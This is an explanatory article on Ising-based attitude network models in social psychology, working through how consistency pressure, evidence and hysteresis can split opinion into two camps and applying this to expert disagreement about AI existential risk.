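# Attitude network models: how pressure for consistency can split opinion in two, and what they predict for expert views on AI risk

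## Attitudes as networks, and what a split in opinion is

Attitude network models are mathematical models in social psychology that represent a person's attitude towards something, such as a politician or a vaccine, as a set of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that influence one another. Psychologists, mostly at the University of Amsterdam, developed the best-known versions from the mid-2010s onwards, using mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Their main result about polarization is that a person's overall attitude tends to sit near the middle when their beliefs are under little pressure to agree with each other, and at one of two extremes when that pressure is strong, even if the evidence favours neither extreme.

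That result may help explain why two people with similar training can read much the same material on advanced AI and disagree on almost every question about it. One expects it to arrive suddenly, resist control and pursue goals of its own, while the other expects gradual progress and a useful, manageable tool. Such broad disagreement would be odd if each person had judged the questions separately.

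Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly forecasters with strong general track records, gave 0.12%. The participants exchanged arguments and evidence for weeks in the spring of 2023, but this changed their views less than one would expect if they disagreed because they didn't know the other side's case. Different goals don't obviously explain the split either, since *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, notes that it persists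 despite a shared interest in AI that benefits humanity.

### Beliefs, credences and links

*Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a target, such as a person, object, idea or policy. On this usual view, the evaluation summarizes their beliefs, feelings and memories. *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2016) instead defines the attitude as the reactions themselves and the influences between them, which together form an attitude network.

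Each belief, feeling or behaviour in the network is a node. In versions built on the Ising model, a node is +1 if the person endorses the belief and −1 if they do not. A link joins two nodes that influence each other, and its strength, ω, can be positive or negative. If ω is positive, endorsing one belief makes the other more likely; if it is negative, less likely. If ω is zero, the two have no direct influence on each other. *Idealized Modeling of Psychological Dynamics* (Dalege, Haslbeck and Marsman, 2022) gives the example of liking someone. Judging a person kind, judging them honest, feeling affection and spending time with them all support one another, and the overall attitude is the sum of the nodes. Information from outside the network can also influence a node, and this influence is written τ. For example, watching the person return a lost wallet would support "honest", while seeing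 them act selfishly would count against it.

This literature uses "belief" broadly. Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of Beliefs*, include assumptions about the state of the world, moral and political views, evaluations and preferences. "Credence" is a narrower term, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55, which a node with only two states cannot represent.

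Three questions about AI matter most here. Takeoff is the speed at which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff leaves developers little time to find and correct mistakes, so people who expect one have a reason to expect more trouble with alignment. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People who rate it high have a reason to expect that any goals an AI acquires will be the wrong ones. Agency is the degree to which advanced AI will have and pursue its own goals rather than act only as a tool. A system with goals might work on improving itself, which would speed up takeoff, while a tool has no goals that could go wrong. Field asked 111 AI experts about the statement "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" and found that their answers were associated with their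 answers to several other questions about risk.

These are ordinary reasons, and a link can represent a sound inference. The problem arises when influence also runs back along the link. Dalege and colleagues argue that influence in a formed attitude runs both ways, so that judging a politician caring supports judging them honest, and vice versa. Someone who concludes from fast takeoff that alignment is hard, and then treats hard alignment as further support for fast takeoff, has used the same evidence twice.

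Pressure for consistency also doesn't favor either side. Suppose a person answers yes or no to three questions (will takeoff be fast, will alignment be hard, will AI be an agent) and all three links between them are positive. Of the eight possible sets of answers, only all yes and all no contain no conflict. Each of the other six puts two of the three links in conflict. A person who wants only to be consistent can therefore settle equally comfortably on all yes (the worried set) or all no (the relaxed set), and a small early difference in what two people read might decide which one each adopts.

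### Correlated, extreme, two-peaked

Talk of a "split" in opinion conflates three different patterns in a group's answers. Answers to different questions may be correlated, so that knowing a person's answer to one helps predict their answer to another. Answers may be extreme, meaning close to 0% or 100%. Or they may be bimodal, with two peaks and a dip between them, rather than unimodal, with one peak. The invented figures below show that each pattern can occur without the others. Each row gives the credences of eight people, in per cent, with the people in the same order for both questions.

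| Group | Takeoff will be fast | Alignment will be hard | Correlated? | Extreme? | Two peaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65 | 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7, 6, 4, 2, 5, 3, 5, 8 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 35, 35, 35, 35, 65, 65, 65, 65 | 35, 35, 65, 65, 35, 35, 65, 65 | No | No | Yes |
| D | 5, 5, 10, 10, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 5, 10, 5, 10, 90, 95, 90, 95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

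Only group D looks like two camps. In group A, each person's answers to the two questions are perfectly consistent, but most people are close to undecided. Nearly everyone in group B thinks both claims are false. Group C splits in two on each question, but a person's view on takeoff doesn't predict their view on alignment.

In Group C, the averages of each person's two answers are 35, 35, 50, 50, 50, 50, 65 and 65, which have a single peak in the middle. This matters for reading the models because an Ising node has only two states, so the two peaks they describe are in the sum over all the nodes. That sum has two peaks only if people's answers line up across questions.

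Political scientists have run into the same confusion. In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) point out that researchers usually measure polarization by how widely opinions on a single issue vary, and that by this measure Americans had not polarized over two or three decades. They proposed looking at rising correlations between issues as well. *Pluralistic Collapse*, which draws on 44 years of the General Social Survey, likewise describes polarization as the spread of existing social and political alignments to an ever wider range of opinions. Fiorina (2024) illustrates the two-peaked kind of split by contrasting a bell curve with a distribution that has most people in the tails and few in the middle. He disputes the popular claim that American opinion has gone from the first to the second.

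Neither of the AI examples above is evidence of two peaks in opinion. Yampolskiy and LeCun are two individuals, and many people could hold views between theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people for each side because they disagreed strongly, so the distance between the groups shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how many are in the middle. A survey taken once can measure correlations across a group, but a link is a claim about what happens inside one person's head, so inferring links from correlations takes further argument.

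### From dissonance to networks

The idea that people want their opinions to fit together is much older than attitude network models. Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, considered the relations between a person, a friend and a third thing, such as a book the friend wrote. If the person likes both the friend and the book, the three relations are in balance. If the person likes the friend but dislikes the book, they are under pressure to like the book more, like the friend less, or decide that the friend hardly wrote it. Where no change is possible, Heider expected tension. Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, extended the theory beyond Heider's small configurations using graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. According to Simply Psychology's *Balance Theory of Attitudes*, a triangle is balanced if the product of the signs of its three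 relations is positive. Attitude networks with positive and negative links are recognizably descended from this theory.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance added a motive for consistency. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) compares dissonance, the state of knowing things that do not fit together, with hunger, because both drive a person to reduce them. In one experiment, students spent an hour on a boring task and then agreed to tell the next student that it had been fun. Some were paid $1 for this and others $20. Those paid $1 later rated the task more favourably than those paid $20. Festinger's explanation was that $20 is reason enough to lie, while a student paid only $1 can restore consistency by coming to believe what he said.

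More recent evidence for dissonance theory is mixed. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries write essays. Some wrote against their own opinion with a sense of free choice, some did so with little choice, and others wrote on a neutral topic. The theory predicts more attitude change under free choice, but the study found no significant difference. Participants who argued against their own view did shift, however, compared with those who wrote the neutral essay. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, one of the researchers, Sleegers, reads this shift as support for the core of the theory, while another, Vaidis, stresses the doubt the study casts on the method. Network models need only the weaker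 finding that changing one element tends to move the others. The study doesn't firmly establish even that, since people who spend time composing arguments may simply persuade themselves.

Neither Heider nor Festinger explained why some attitudes vary by degree while others fall into two kinds. In 1994 Bibb Latané and Andrzej Nowak proposed that the difference depends on how much people care. In their account, attitudes people care little about behave like a dimension, with opinions that form a bell curve and change gradually. Attitudes people care about behave like categories, with opinions that cluster at the extremes and change in sudden jumps. The theory doesn't always predict two peaks, because opinions may cluster at only one extreme. Latané and Nowak took the idea from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about how smooth changes in causes can have abrupt effects. Its standard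 example is a dog that is both angry and frightened, which may attack or flee but is unlikely to stand there indifferent.

In *Sudden transitions in attitudes* (2003), Han van der Maas and colleagues later fitted such a catastrophe model to large data sets on political attitudes, with involvement and information as the two drivers, and found support for it. Even so, Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues wrote in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025) that nobody had systematically studied whether involvement makes attitudes extreme. The catastrophe model also left out the beliefs that make up an attitude and included only a position, an involvement score and an information score.

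The Causal Attitude Network model of 2016, which van der Maas co-authored, directly links a person's answers to questions about an attitude. An older way of measuring attitudes treated the answers like thermometers in one room, which agree because they share a cause and not because they affect each other. Dalege and colleagues thought this was implausible for beliefs. Someone who believes that snakes are dangerous fears them because of that belief, and people tend to bring "snakes are useful" into line with "snakes help maintain ecological balance". The model also assigns every combination of beliefs an energy, which is high when linked beliefs conflict, and makes combinations with low energy more probable.

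The paper's worked example concerns Bob, a supporter of Barack Obama who thinks Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader. The three beliefs have moderately strong positive links, and a mild outside influence favours each. Then a strong argument turns the outside influence on "competent" negative. With the paper's figures, Bob has about a 44% chance of still holding all three beliefs, about a 24% chance of having abandoned all three, and only about an 11% chance of having given up "competent" alone. He is therefore most likely to keep all three beliefs, but if he does not, he is more likely to turn against Obama altogether than to give up only the belief that the argument addressed.

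Dalege and colleagues assume that people want their beliefs to be accurate as well as consistent, and sometimes the truth is mixed. Their model accommodates both aims through clustering. Beliefs about a politician's warmth are closely linked to each other, as are beliefs about competence, but only a few links join the two groups, so a person can think a candidate kind but incompetent with little inconsistency. In data on 2,257 Americans from the 1984 election, the estimated networks for Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale had the expected structure, but only narrowly. Reagan's network scored 1.16 on an index of this structure, while random networks scored as high as 1.13.

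In this model a strong attitude is one with strong links. Later versions add a single parameter for the whole network, the consistency pressure (β), which sets how strongly its beliefs are pushed towards agreement. Dalege and colleagues in 2022 tied β to the importance of the subject and the attention a person gives it. In their 2024 theory, attention matters because conflicting beliefs cause discomfort only when a person thinks about them together. For example, someone can believe that vaccines are effective and also dangerous, and feel no discomfort until something brings both beliefs to mind. The theory also includes beliefs about what other people think, so disagreeing with friends can cause dissonance too.

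The models were developed mainly for public attitudes, especially towards candidates and vaccines. Extending them to experts' credences about AI requires further assumptions. An attitude is an evaluation, but "takeoff will be fast" is a forecast that events can prove wrong. The extension also needs some way to relate a credence of 0.3 to nodes that are either on or off. Experts presumably care more than most voters about being accurate, which in the 2016 model works against consistency. But they also think about their subject constantly, and in the later versions attention increases the pressure for consistency. We can't tell from data on voters which of these effects is larger.

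## How an energy model turns one peak into two

Given a formula for the energy of a set of beliefs, a few lines of arithmetic show how pressure for consistency can split the distribution of an attitude into two peaks.

### From energy to probability

Finnemann, Borsboom and colleagues (2021), in *The Theoretical and Statistical Ising Model*, give the example of a vegetarian attitude, in which a person's eating habits line up with their beliefs and feelings about the meat industry, the climate and health. Suppose the person either accepts or rejects each of several statements on these subjects. Write bᵢ for the value of belief number i, which is +1 or −1 as before. The energy H of a whole set of answers is

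H = −Σ τᵢbᵢ − Σ ωᵢⱼbᵢbⱼ

The first sum runs over the beliefs. If the outside influence τᵢ is positive, accepting belief i lowers the energy and rejecting the belief raises it. The second sum counts each pair of beliefs once. The product bᵢbⱼ is +1 if the person gives the same answer to both beliefs and −1 if the answers differ. When the link ωᵢⱼ is positive, matching answers therefore lower the energy by ωᵢⱼ, and differing answers raise it by the same amount.

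Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, use this function for attitudes towards presidential candidates. They convert energy into probability with the formula

P = exp(−βH) / Z

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and Z is the sum of exp(−βH) over all possible sets of answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The consistency pressure β sets how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities.

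Suppose two beliefs, "meat production harms the climate" and "I ought to eat less meat", are joined by a link of strength 1, with no outside influence. The energy is −1 if the answers match and +1 if they conflict. With β = 1, accepting both has a probability of 44%, as does rejecting both, while each of the two conflicting combinations has a probability of 6%. With β = 0.1, each matching combination has a probability of 27.5% and each conflicting one 22.5%, so the link hardly matters. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) derives the two limits. At β = 0, every combination is equally likely, whatever its energy. As β grows without limit, the combinations with the lowest energy share all the probability equally.

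The formula gives the probability of each combination but not how a person moves from one to another. The 2022 chapter by Dalege and colleagues adds a rule for this. At each step, the model picks one belief at random, and the person reverses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔH)), where ΔH is the change in energy the reversal would cause. Reversals that would lower the energy happen more than half the time, while those that would raise it are still possible but happen less than half the time. Over a long run, this rule produces each combination as often as the formula predicts. The same distribution therefore describes one person followed for a very long time, or many people with identical networks questioned once.

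In the energy function, rejecting two linked beliefs counts as being as consistent as accepting both. Finnemann and colleagues point out that this follows from coding acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1. If rejection were 0 instead, the product of two rejected beliefs would be 0, and only accepting both would lower the energy. They think the +1 and −1 coding suits political attitudes, where disliking one thing about a candidate may well make a person dislike other things about them.

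Links can also be negative, as between "meat is healthy" and "I ought to eat less meat". Often this is a matter of wording, because replacing the first statement with "meat is unhealthy" makes the link positive. In some networks, no rewording makes every link positive. If A supports B, B supports C, and A counts against C, at least one link is always in conflict. Hohm calls this "frustration", a term from physics, and Heider's successors call such a triangle unbalanced. With three links of equal strength, six of the eight combinations tie for the lowest energy, so strong pressure spreads people over six positions instead of gathering them at two. The split into two camps therefore depends on the links being mostly compatible. The calculations below assume that they are all positive.

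### Ten beliefs

Suppose a person has ten beliefs, each linked to every other with the same strength ω, and no outside influence. There are 45 pairs. If all ten beliefs agree, every pair matches and the energy is −45ω. If five are positive and five negative, 20 pairs match and 25 conflict, so the energy is +5ω. A combination is more likely when its energy is lower, which favors agreement. But only one combination has all ten beliefs positive, while 252 have exactly five positive. Opinions cluster at the extremes if the difference in energy outweighs the difference in numbers, and in the middle if it does not.

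Because all the links are equal, the energy depends only on k, the number of positive beliefs. Let S be the sum of the ten beliefs, which equals 2k − 10. Squaring S counts every pair twice and adds ten squares, each equal to 1, so the sum over pairs is (S² − 10)/2. The −10 multiplies every combination by the same factor, so it cancels. The probability of having k positive beliefs is therefore proportional to

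C(10, k) · exp(βω(2k − 10)²/2)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k beliefs out of ten. The table gives the resulting probabilities in per cent for four values of βω. Where a column covers two values of k, each of them has the probability shown.

| βω | 5 positive | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
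| 0.05 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 9.8 | 35.8 |

At βω = 0 the beliefs behave like ten independent coin tosses. At 0.05 the links flatten the distribution, but an even split is still the most likely result. At 0.2 the person holds all ten beliefs or rejects all ten more than 70% of the time, and an even split is very unlikely. The distribution is symmetrical in every row because nothing in the set-up favours accepting over rejecting.

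The even split stops being the peak when six positive beliefs become more likely than five. Six positive beliefs can occur in 210 ways and five in 252, a ratio of 5/6, but moving from five to six also multiplies the probability of each combination by exp(2βω). The two totals are equally likely when exp(2βω) = 6/5, which gives βω = 0.091. Above this value the peaks move outwards quickly. They are at 6 and 4 when βω is just over 0.091, at 7 and 3 from 0.093, at 8 and 2 from 0.098, at 9 and 1 from 0.107, and at 10 and 0 from 0.128. An increase of about 40% in βω therefore moves the most likely attitude from evenly mixed to unanimous.

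Just past the threshold, the split is too small to see clearly. At βω = 0.1 the distribution has two peaks, but they reach 10.3% and the dip between them falls to 9.6%. In a survey of a few hundred people, this would be hard to distinguish from a flat distribution.

The rule for reversing a belief shows how the two sides form. With βω = 0.2 and an even split, every belief conflicts with five of the others and matches only four, so the person has a 60% chance of reversing whichever one comes up. If that leaves six positive beliefs and four negative, each negative belief conflicts with six others and matches three, and its chance of reversal rises to 77%. At seven to three it is 88%. Once all ten are positive, the chance of reversing any one of them is under 3%, and if one does change, the person has a 97% chance of changing it back the next time it comes up. Orr, Teti and colleagues (2025),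 in *Theoretical Note*, reach a similar conclusion from a simplified network with a single stable pattern and no randomness. Reversing one belief has almost no lasting effect when the network is near that pattern, and matters only when about half of the beliefs are out of line with it.

Dalege and colleagues found the same change from one peak to two in their 2022 simulations of ten-belief networks. With β = 1/1000, the belief sums of 10,000 networks formed a bell shape around zero. With β = 1/50, they clustered near −10 and +10. The researchers also followed a single network for 1,000 steps. It hovered around zero when β was low and moved back and forth between the two extremes when β was high.

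### The threshold in a larger network

Adding up every combination is easy for ten equally linked beliefs, but with unequal links the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable as beliefs are added. Physicists therefore use an approximation called mean-field theory, which replaces each neighbour's influence with that of an average neighbour.

Start with one belief and hold the others fixed. If the others add up to R, accepting the belief instead of rejecting it lowers the energy by 2(ωR + τ), so the odds of acceptance are exp(2β(ωR + τ)) to 1. The average value of the belief over time is then tanh(β(ωR + τ)). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and it is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. Let m be the average value of a belief in the network, so that m = 0 means an even mixture and m = 1 means that the person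 accepts everything. The approximation replaces R, which fluctuates, with its average, (N − 1)m, where N is the number of beliefs. Since every belief is in the same position, its average must equal m as well:

m = tanh(β(ω(N − 1)m + τ))

With no outside influence, m = 0 always solves this equation. Whether there are other solutions depends on βω(N − 1), the combined pull of all the other beliefs on any one belief. If the combined pull is 0.5 and the average starts at 0.1, applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.05, then 0.025, and the average shrinks to zero. If the combined pull is 1.8, the same start gives 0.18, 0.31, 0.51, 0.72 and 0.86, and the average settles at 0.93. Starting at −0.1 leads to −0.93. Zero is still a solution, but it is unstable because any small departure from it grows.

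The boundary between the two cases is where the right-hand side has a slope of exactly 1 at m = 0, which gives

βω(N − 1) = 1

Just above this boundary, the two solutions separate quickly. With a combined pull of 1.1, only 10% above the threshold, m is about +0.50 or −0.50, so three in four beliefs are on the same side. A graph of this change looks like a fork with a handle and two prongs, so mathematicians call it a pitchfork bifurcation.

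For ten beliefs the rule gives a threshold of βω = 1/9, or about 0.111, while the exact count gave 0.091. They differ because the rule's approximation uses an average, which at m = 0 treats the other nine beliefs as exactly balanced. In a real five-to-five split, each belief matches four of the others and conflicts with five, so it is already under slight pressure to change, and the even split gives way at a lower βω. This imbalance matters less in larger networks. For an even number of beliefs N, the exact threshold is ½ ln(1 + 2/N), where ln is the natural logarithm. With 100 beliefs that is 0.0099, against 0.0101 from the approximation. For a network as small as three questions about AI, the approximation is too rough to use, and it is simpler to list all eight combinations.

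Real attitude networks probably don't link every belief to every other. Finnemann and colleagues simulated 40 beliefs with an average of four neighbours each and link strengths averaging about 1. The approximation, with four neighbours in place of N − 1, puts the threshold at β = 0.25, and the split appeared at around 0.225 in the simulation. They note that the approximation works better in larger and denser networks, and that their simulation does not show the sudden change at the threshold very clearly. Hohm explains that a finite network has no true discontinuity, only a change that gets steeper as the network grows. Water freezes sharply because even a bucket of it contains an enormous number of molecules. With ten beliefs the change is gradual, as the table shows, so we shouldn't expect a precise level of involvement at which a person's attitude splits in two.

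Many papers put the threshold at β = 1, which is the same result under a different convention. In *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs*, Dembo and Montanari (2009) divide the strength of every link by the number of nodes, so the combined pull on each node stays about the same however many there are. They introduce the model with an example about opinions, in which each node is a person who tends to follow the majority of a group. Attitude network models apply the same mathematics within one person's mind.

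The convention affects what the model predicts. If links keep their strength as a network grows, adding beliefs is enough to cause a split. With βω = 0.06, a network of ten beliefs has one peak and a network of 20 has two. Under this convention, a person who learns ten more considerations, each tied to all the old ones, will be drawn towards an extreme even though no single link has changed. If links weaken in proportion as the network grows, adding beliefs does not have this effect. The mathematics allows both possibilities, so deciding between them would take measurements of real networks of different sizes.

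The number of beliefs also affects how easily a person can change sides. Someone who changes one belief at a time has to pass through an even split to go from mostly positive to mostly negative. With ten beliefs and βω = 0.2, an even split is about 1% as likely as either unanimous state, so a person will occasionally cross. With 100 beliefs and the same combined pull of 1.8, an even split is less than a ten-billionth as likely as either peak, and in practice nobody crosses. So when networks are large, two peaks in a population have to come from people who started on different sides.

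*Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model* (Waldorp, Pham and van der Maas, 2025) finds that beliefs on a graded scale show a similar transition at a different threshold, so allowing only two values restricts the model less than it may seem to.

### Outside influence, sudden jumps and hysteresis

Now suppose the evidence slightly favours one side, so that every belief receives the same small push toward acceptance, βτ = 0.1. Without links between beliefs, the person would accept each one 55% of the time. In the ten-belief network with βω = 0.2, they accept each one 84% of the time. Their overall attitude is positive 86% of the time and negative 14% of the time, so there are still two peaks, but the positive one is much higher.

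Whether this amplification is a mistake depends on where the push comes from, but the model's energy function treats all sources the same way. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence each favour a different belief at odds of 1.22 to 1, and the beliefs really are all true or all false together. The person should then become fairly confident, because the odds multiply to 7.4 to 1, or 88%. If one news story pushes on all ten beliefs at once, the same 84% comes from counting that story many times.

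Dembo and Montanari prove that in a very large network above the threshold, the long-run distribution has two peaks only when the outside influence is exactly zero. Any constant influence in one direction, however weak, eventually leaves nearly all the probability on that side. So if evidence leans even slightly one way and people have unlimited time to respond, the model predicts that a large network will agree at one extreme. Opinion stays divided only if the evidence is balanced, people receive different evidence, or those on the less favoured side get stuck there.

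People get stuck because the less favoured side can remain stable for a long time. Take ten beliefs with βω = 0.2, so that the combined pull is 1.8, and let βτ = 0.2, a push that would lead a person to accept an unlinked belief 60% of the time. The mean-field equation is now m = tanh(1.8m + 0.2), and it has three solutions:

- m = 0.96, at which the person accepts about 98% of the beliefs;
- m = −0.88, at which they accept about 6%;
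- m = −0.26, which is unstable and marks the boundary between the other two.

The same evidence can therefore lead people to opposite positions. Someone whose average starts above −0.26 ends up accepting almost everything, and someone who starts below it ends up rejecting almost everything. With weaker links, at βω = 0.05, the equation has a single solution, m = 0.34, which people reach from any starting point.

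In the exact ten-belief model, the negative position is only temporary, because chance reversals eventually make most of the person's beliefs positive. Under the rule for reversing one belief at a time, a person who begins by rejecting all ten needs about 370 steps on average to reach a positive majority. A person who begins by accepting all ten needs about 7,500 steps to reach a negative majority. Given enough time, both spend about 97% of it on the positive side, but over any short period their starting beliefs affect their position far more than the evidence does.

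This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it can be seen when the evidence changes slowly. With a combined pull of 1.8 and evidence strongly against, the person rejects nearly everything. As the evidence becomes more favourable, the average rises only a little until βτ reaches 0.395, a level at which the person would accept an unlinked belief 69% of the time. There the negative solution disappears and the average jumps from −0.67 to 0.97. If the evidence then weakens, the person stays positive until βτ falls to −0.395, where they would accept an unlinked belief only 31% of the time, and the average becomes negative again.

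Both positions survive over a wider range of evidence as the combined pull grows. The table gives this range for ten beliefs, measuring evidence by how often the person would accept a belief that had no links to others.

| Combined pull | βω | Evidence at which both positions are stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | 0.111 or less | None |
| 1.2 | 0.133 | 47% to 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | 40% to 60% |
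| 1.8 | 0.200 | 31% to 69% |
| 2.5 | 0.278 | 14% to 86% |

Drawn on a plane with evidence along one axis and the combined pull along the other, this region is a wedge that starts from a point and opens out. Mathematicians call the point a cusp. The link to the catastrophe model that van der Maas and colleagues fitted to political attitudes in 2003 is quite direct. When m is small, the mean-field equation is approximately

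m³/3 = (βω(N − 1) − 1)m + βτ

which is the standard cubic equation of the cusp catastrophe. Evidence plays the part that information has in the older model, and the combined pull plays the part of involvement. In *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020), van der Maas and two colleagues use this approximation to represent each person in a simulated society, so that a person's opinion changes smoothly or in jumps depending on their attention to the issue.

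In their 2022 chapter, Dalege and colleagues simulated a slow change in evidence by moving the outside influence on a ten-belief network from negative to positive and back, at three levels of β. The outward and return paths were the same at the lowest level and had a wide gap between them at the highest. Since β stands for the importance of the subject, they conclude that people follow the evidence on matters they care little about, but need a disproportionate amount of it to change their minds on matters they care about. When people do change their minds on such matters, they go to the opposite extreme, as when a politician's ardent supporter becomes a fierce opponent. Finnemann and colleagues add that hysteresis makes a change of attitude hard to reverse, because removing whatever caused it is not enough.

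All of this assumes that the evidence pushes every belief the same way. If it instead supports five of the ten beliefs and counts against the other five, with equal strength T, the mixed position that follows the evidence on every belief has energy 5ω − 10T, and a unanimous position has energy −45ω. The mixed position has lower energy when T is more than 5ω. In that case, raising β makes the person more firmly mixed, since β multiplies the evidence as well as the links. Finnemann and colleagues make the general point that when outside influence is strong relative to the links, a higher β aligns beliefs with the evidence rather than with each other. "Consistency pressure" is therefore a slightly misleading name for β, which measures how strictly a person's beliefs follow the whole energy function, including the evidence.

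### Why pressure and link strength are hard to tell apart

In the probability formula, β multiplies all of H, so the links and the outside influence matter only through the products βω and βτ. A person with β = 1, ω = 0.2 and τ = 0.1 has the same distribution of answers as one with β = 2, ω = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, so no survey of their answers, however large, could tell them apart. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only together with the links. Dalege and colleagues got two peaks with β = 1/50, while Finnemann and colleagues used β = 2 to put their network well above its threshold. The pressure in the two networks doesn't differ a hundredfold, because the links differ too. If the ten beliefs in the first network were equally linked, ω would have to be above 4.6 for two peaks to appear, compared with about 1 in the second network.

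If a survey finds one peak among people who care little about an issue and two among people who care a lot, that isn't enough to show that caring more polarizes attitudes by increasing the pressure to be consistent. The second group might feel more of that pressure, but they might instead have more beliefs on the subject, or stronger links between their beliefs, for example because they have heard more arguments connecting them. Any of these differences would raise the combined pull and can produce the second peak.

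Comparing groups can in principle help separate pressure from link strength, because doubling β doubles the weight of both the links and outside influence, while doubling ω doubles only the weight of the links. Finnemann and colleagues describe software that uses this difference to estimate β from several groups at once, but the method works only if the links and the outside influence are the same in every group. People who care about meat-eating have probably read more about it than people who do not, so both their links and their evidence are likely to differ, and the estimate of β would then wrongly include some of that difference. An experiment that raised the same people's attention for a few minutes would be easier to interpret, since their links and evidence would have much less time to change.

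## Simulated populations and the assumptions that produce two camps

A person whose beliefs are under strong pressure to be consistent can settle at either of two extremes. A population of such people does not have to split, because they also influence each other and might all end up on the same side. Researchers have simulated these populations to find out when opinion does split.

### A society of cusps

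*The polarization within and across individuals* simulates a society with the Hierarchical Ising Opinion Model (HIOM). Giving everyone a full network of beliefs would involve an enormous number of link strengths, so van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp replaced each network with its cusp approximation, which describes a person with three numbers. Opinion (O) runs from negative to positive, information (I) serves as outside influence, and attention (A) serves as consistency pressure.

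In the textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* (2024), van der Maas gives a slightly altered version of the rules that runs faster. At each step, a person's opinion moves a little way towards a solution of

O³ = (A − 0.5)O + I

with some random noise. If attention is below 0.5, the equation has one solution and opinion follows information smoothly. Above 0.5 it can have two stable solutions. At an attention of 1, for example, someone with neutral information (I = 0) can hold an opinion of either 0.71 or −0.71, and both sides remain available as long as information lies between about −0.14 and 0.14.

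The other rules concern conversation. More attentive people are more likely to start a conversation, and each conversation raises the attention of both people. Attention fades between conversations, because nobody can care about everything all the time. During a conversation, the two people move towards each other's information, and the less attentive one moves further. With a persuasion strength of 2 and no minimum stubbornness, when someone with an attention of 0 talks to someone with an attention of 1, the first moves 88% of the way to the second's information, and the second moves 12% of the way to the first's.

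In the simulations, talking averages people's information, but this brings their opinions together only when attention is low. When attention is high, the population splits into two camps, which remain even if van der Maas then makes everyone's information fade until it no longer differs between people. The camps disappear only when he lowers attention too. Hysteresis within each person keeps them apart. The result is the same for grids and clustered social networks, although how fast the camps form probably depends on who talks to whom.

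### The persuasion paradox and a way out

In one simulation, most people in a town mildly favour the way things are and pay little attention to the issue, and then a few keen activists arrive. The activists' view spreads quickly at first, and then the town splits. Van der Maas and colleagues call this the persuasion paradox, because the activists ought to win: they start nearly all the conversations and have far more effect on other people's information than other people have on theirs.

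In the equation, a resident with information of −0.3 and attention of 0 has a mildly opposed opinion of −0.44. Suppose talking to activists shifts the resident's information to +0.1, which slightly favours the activists, but also raises the resident's attention to 1. The equation now has two stable solutions, 0.79 and −0.57, and a resident who starts at −0.44 moves to −0.57. The resident opposes the activists more firmly than before, even though the information has shifted in their favour. If the resident's attention had stayed at 0, the same information would have led to an opinion of +0.19.

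How often this happens depends on the settings, and activism can spread further if attention rises more slowly. But people who pay very little attention are also a problem for activists, because their opinions drift back to neutral once nobody is talking to them. Van der Maas points to an online demonstration about the Dutch dispute over Black Pete, a companion of Saint Nicholas traditionally played in blackface.

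Many opinion models assume "bounded confidence", meaning that people only talk to those whose opinions are close enough to their own. Van der Maas and colleagues added this assumption to HIOM and simulated a majority of meat eaters with little interest in the subject and a minority of committed vegetarians. The two groups stopped talking and drifted further apart. To reduce this polarization, the researchers pushed some of the vegetarians into eating meat while leaving their information unchanged. This initially enlarged the majority. Because of hysteresis, these "meat-eating vegetarians" kept their new position for a while. During that time the other meat eaters would talk to them, so vegetarian information spread through the majority.

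The textbook describes this prediction as untested, and van der Maas asks readers to design a study to test it. The equation also limits the prediction. At an attention of 1, a vegetarian whose information is stronger than about 0.14 has no stable meat-eating position, so one who starts eating meat soon returns to vegetarianism. The go-betweens therefore have to be people who care a lot but whose reasons are not overwhelming, and few committed campaigners may fit that description.

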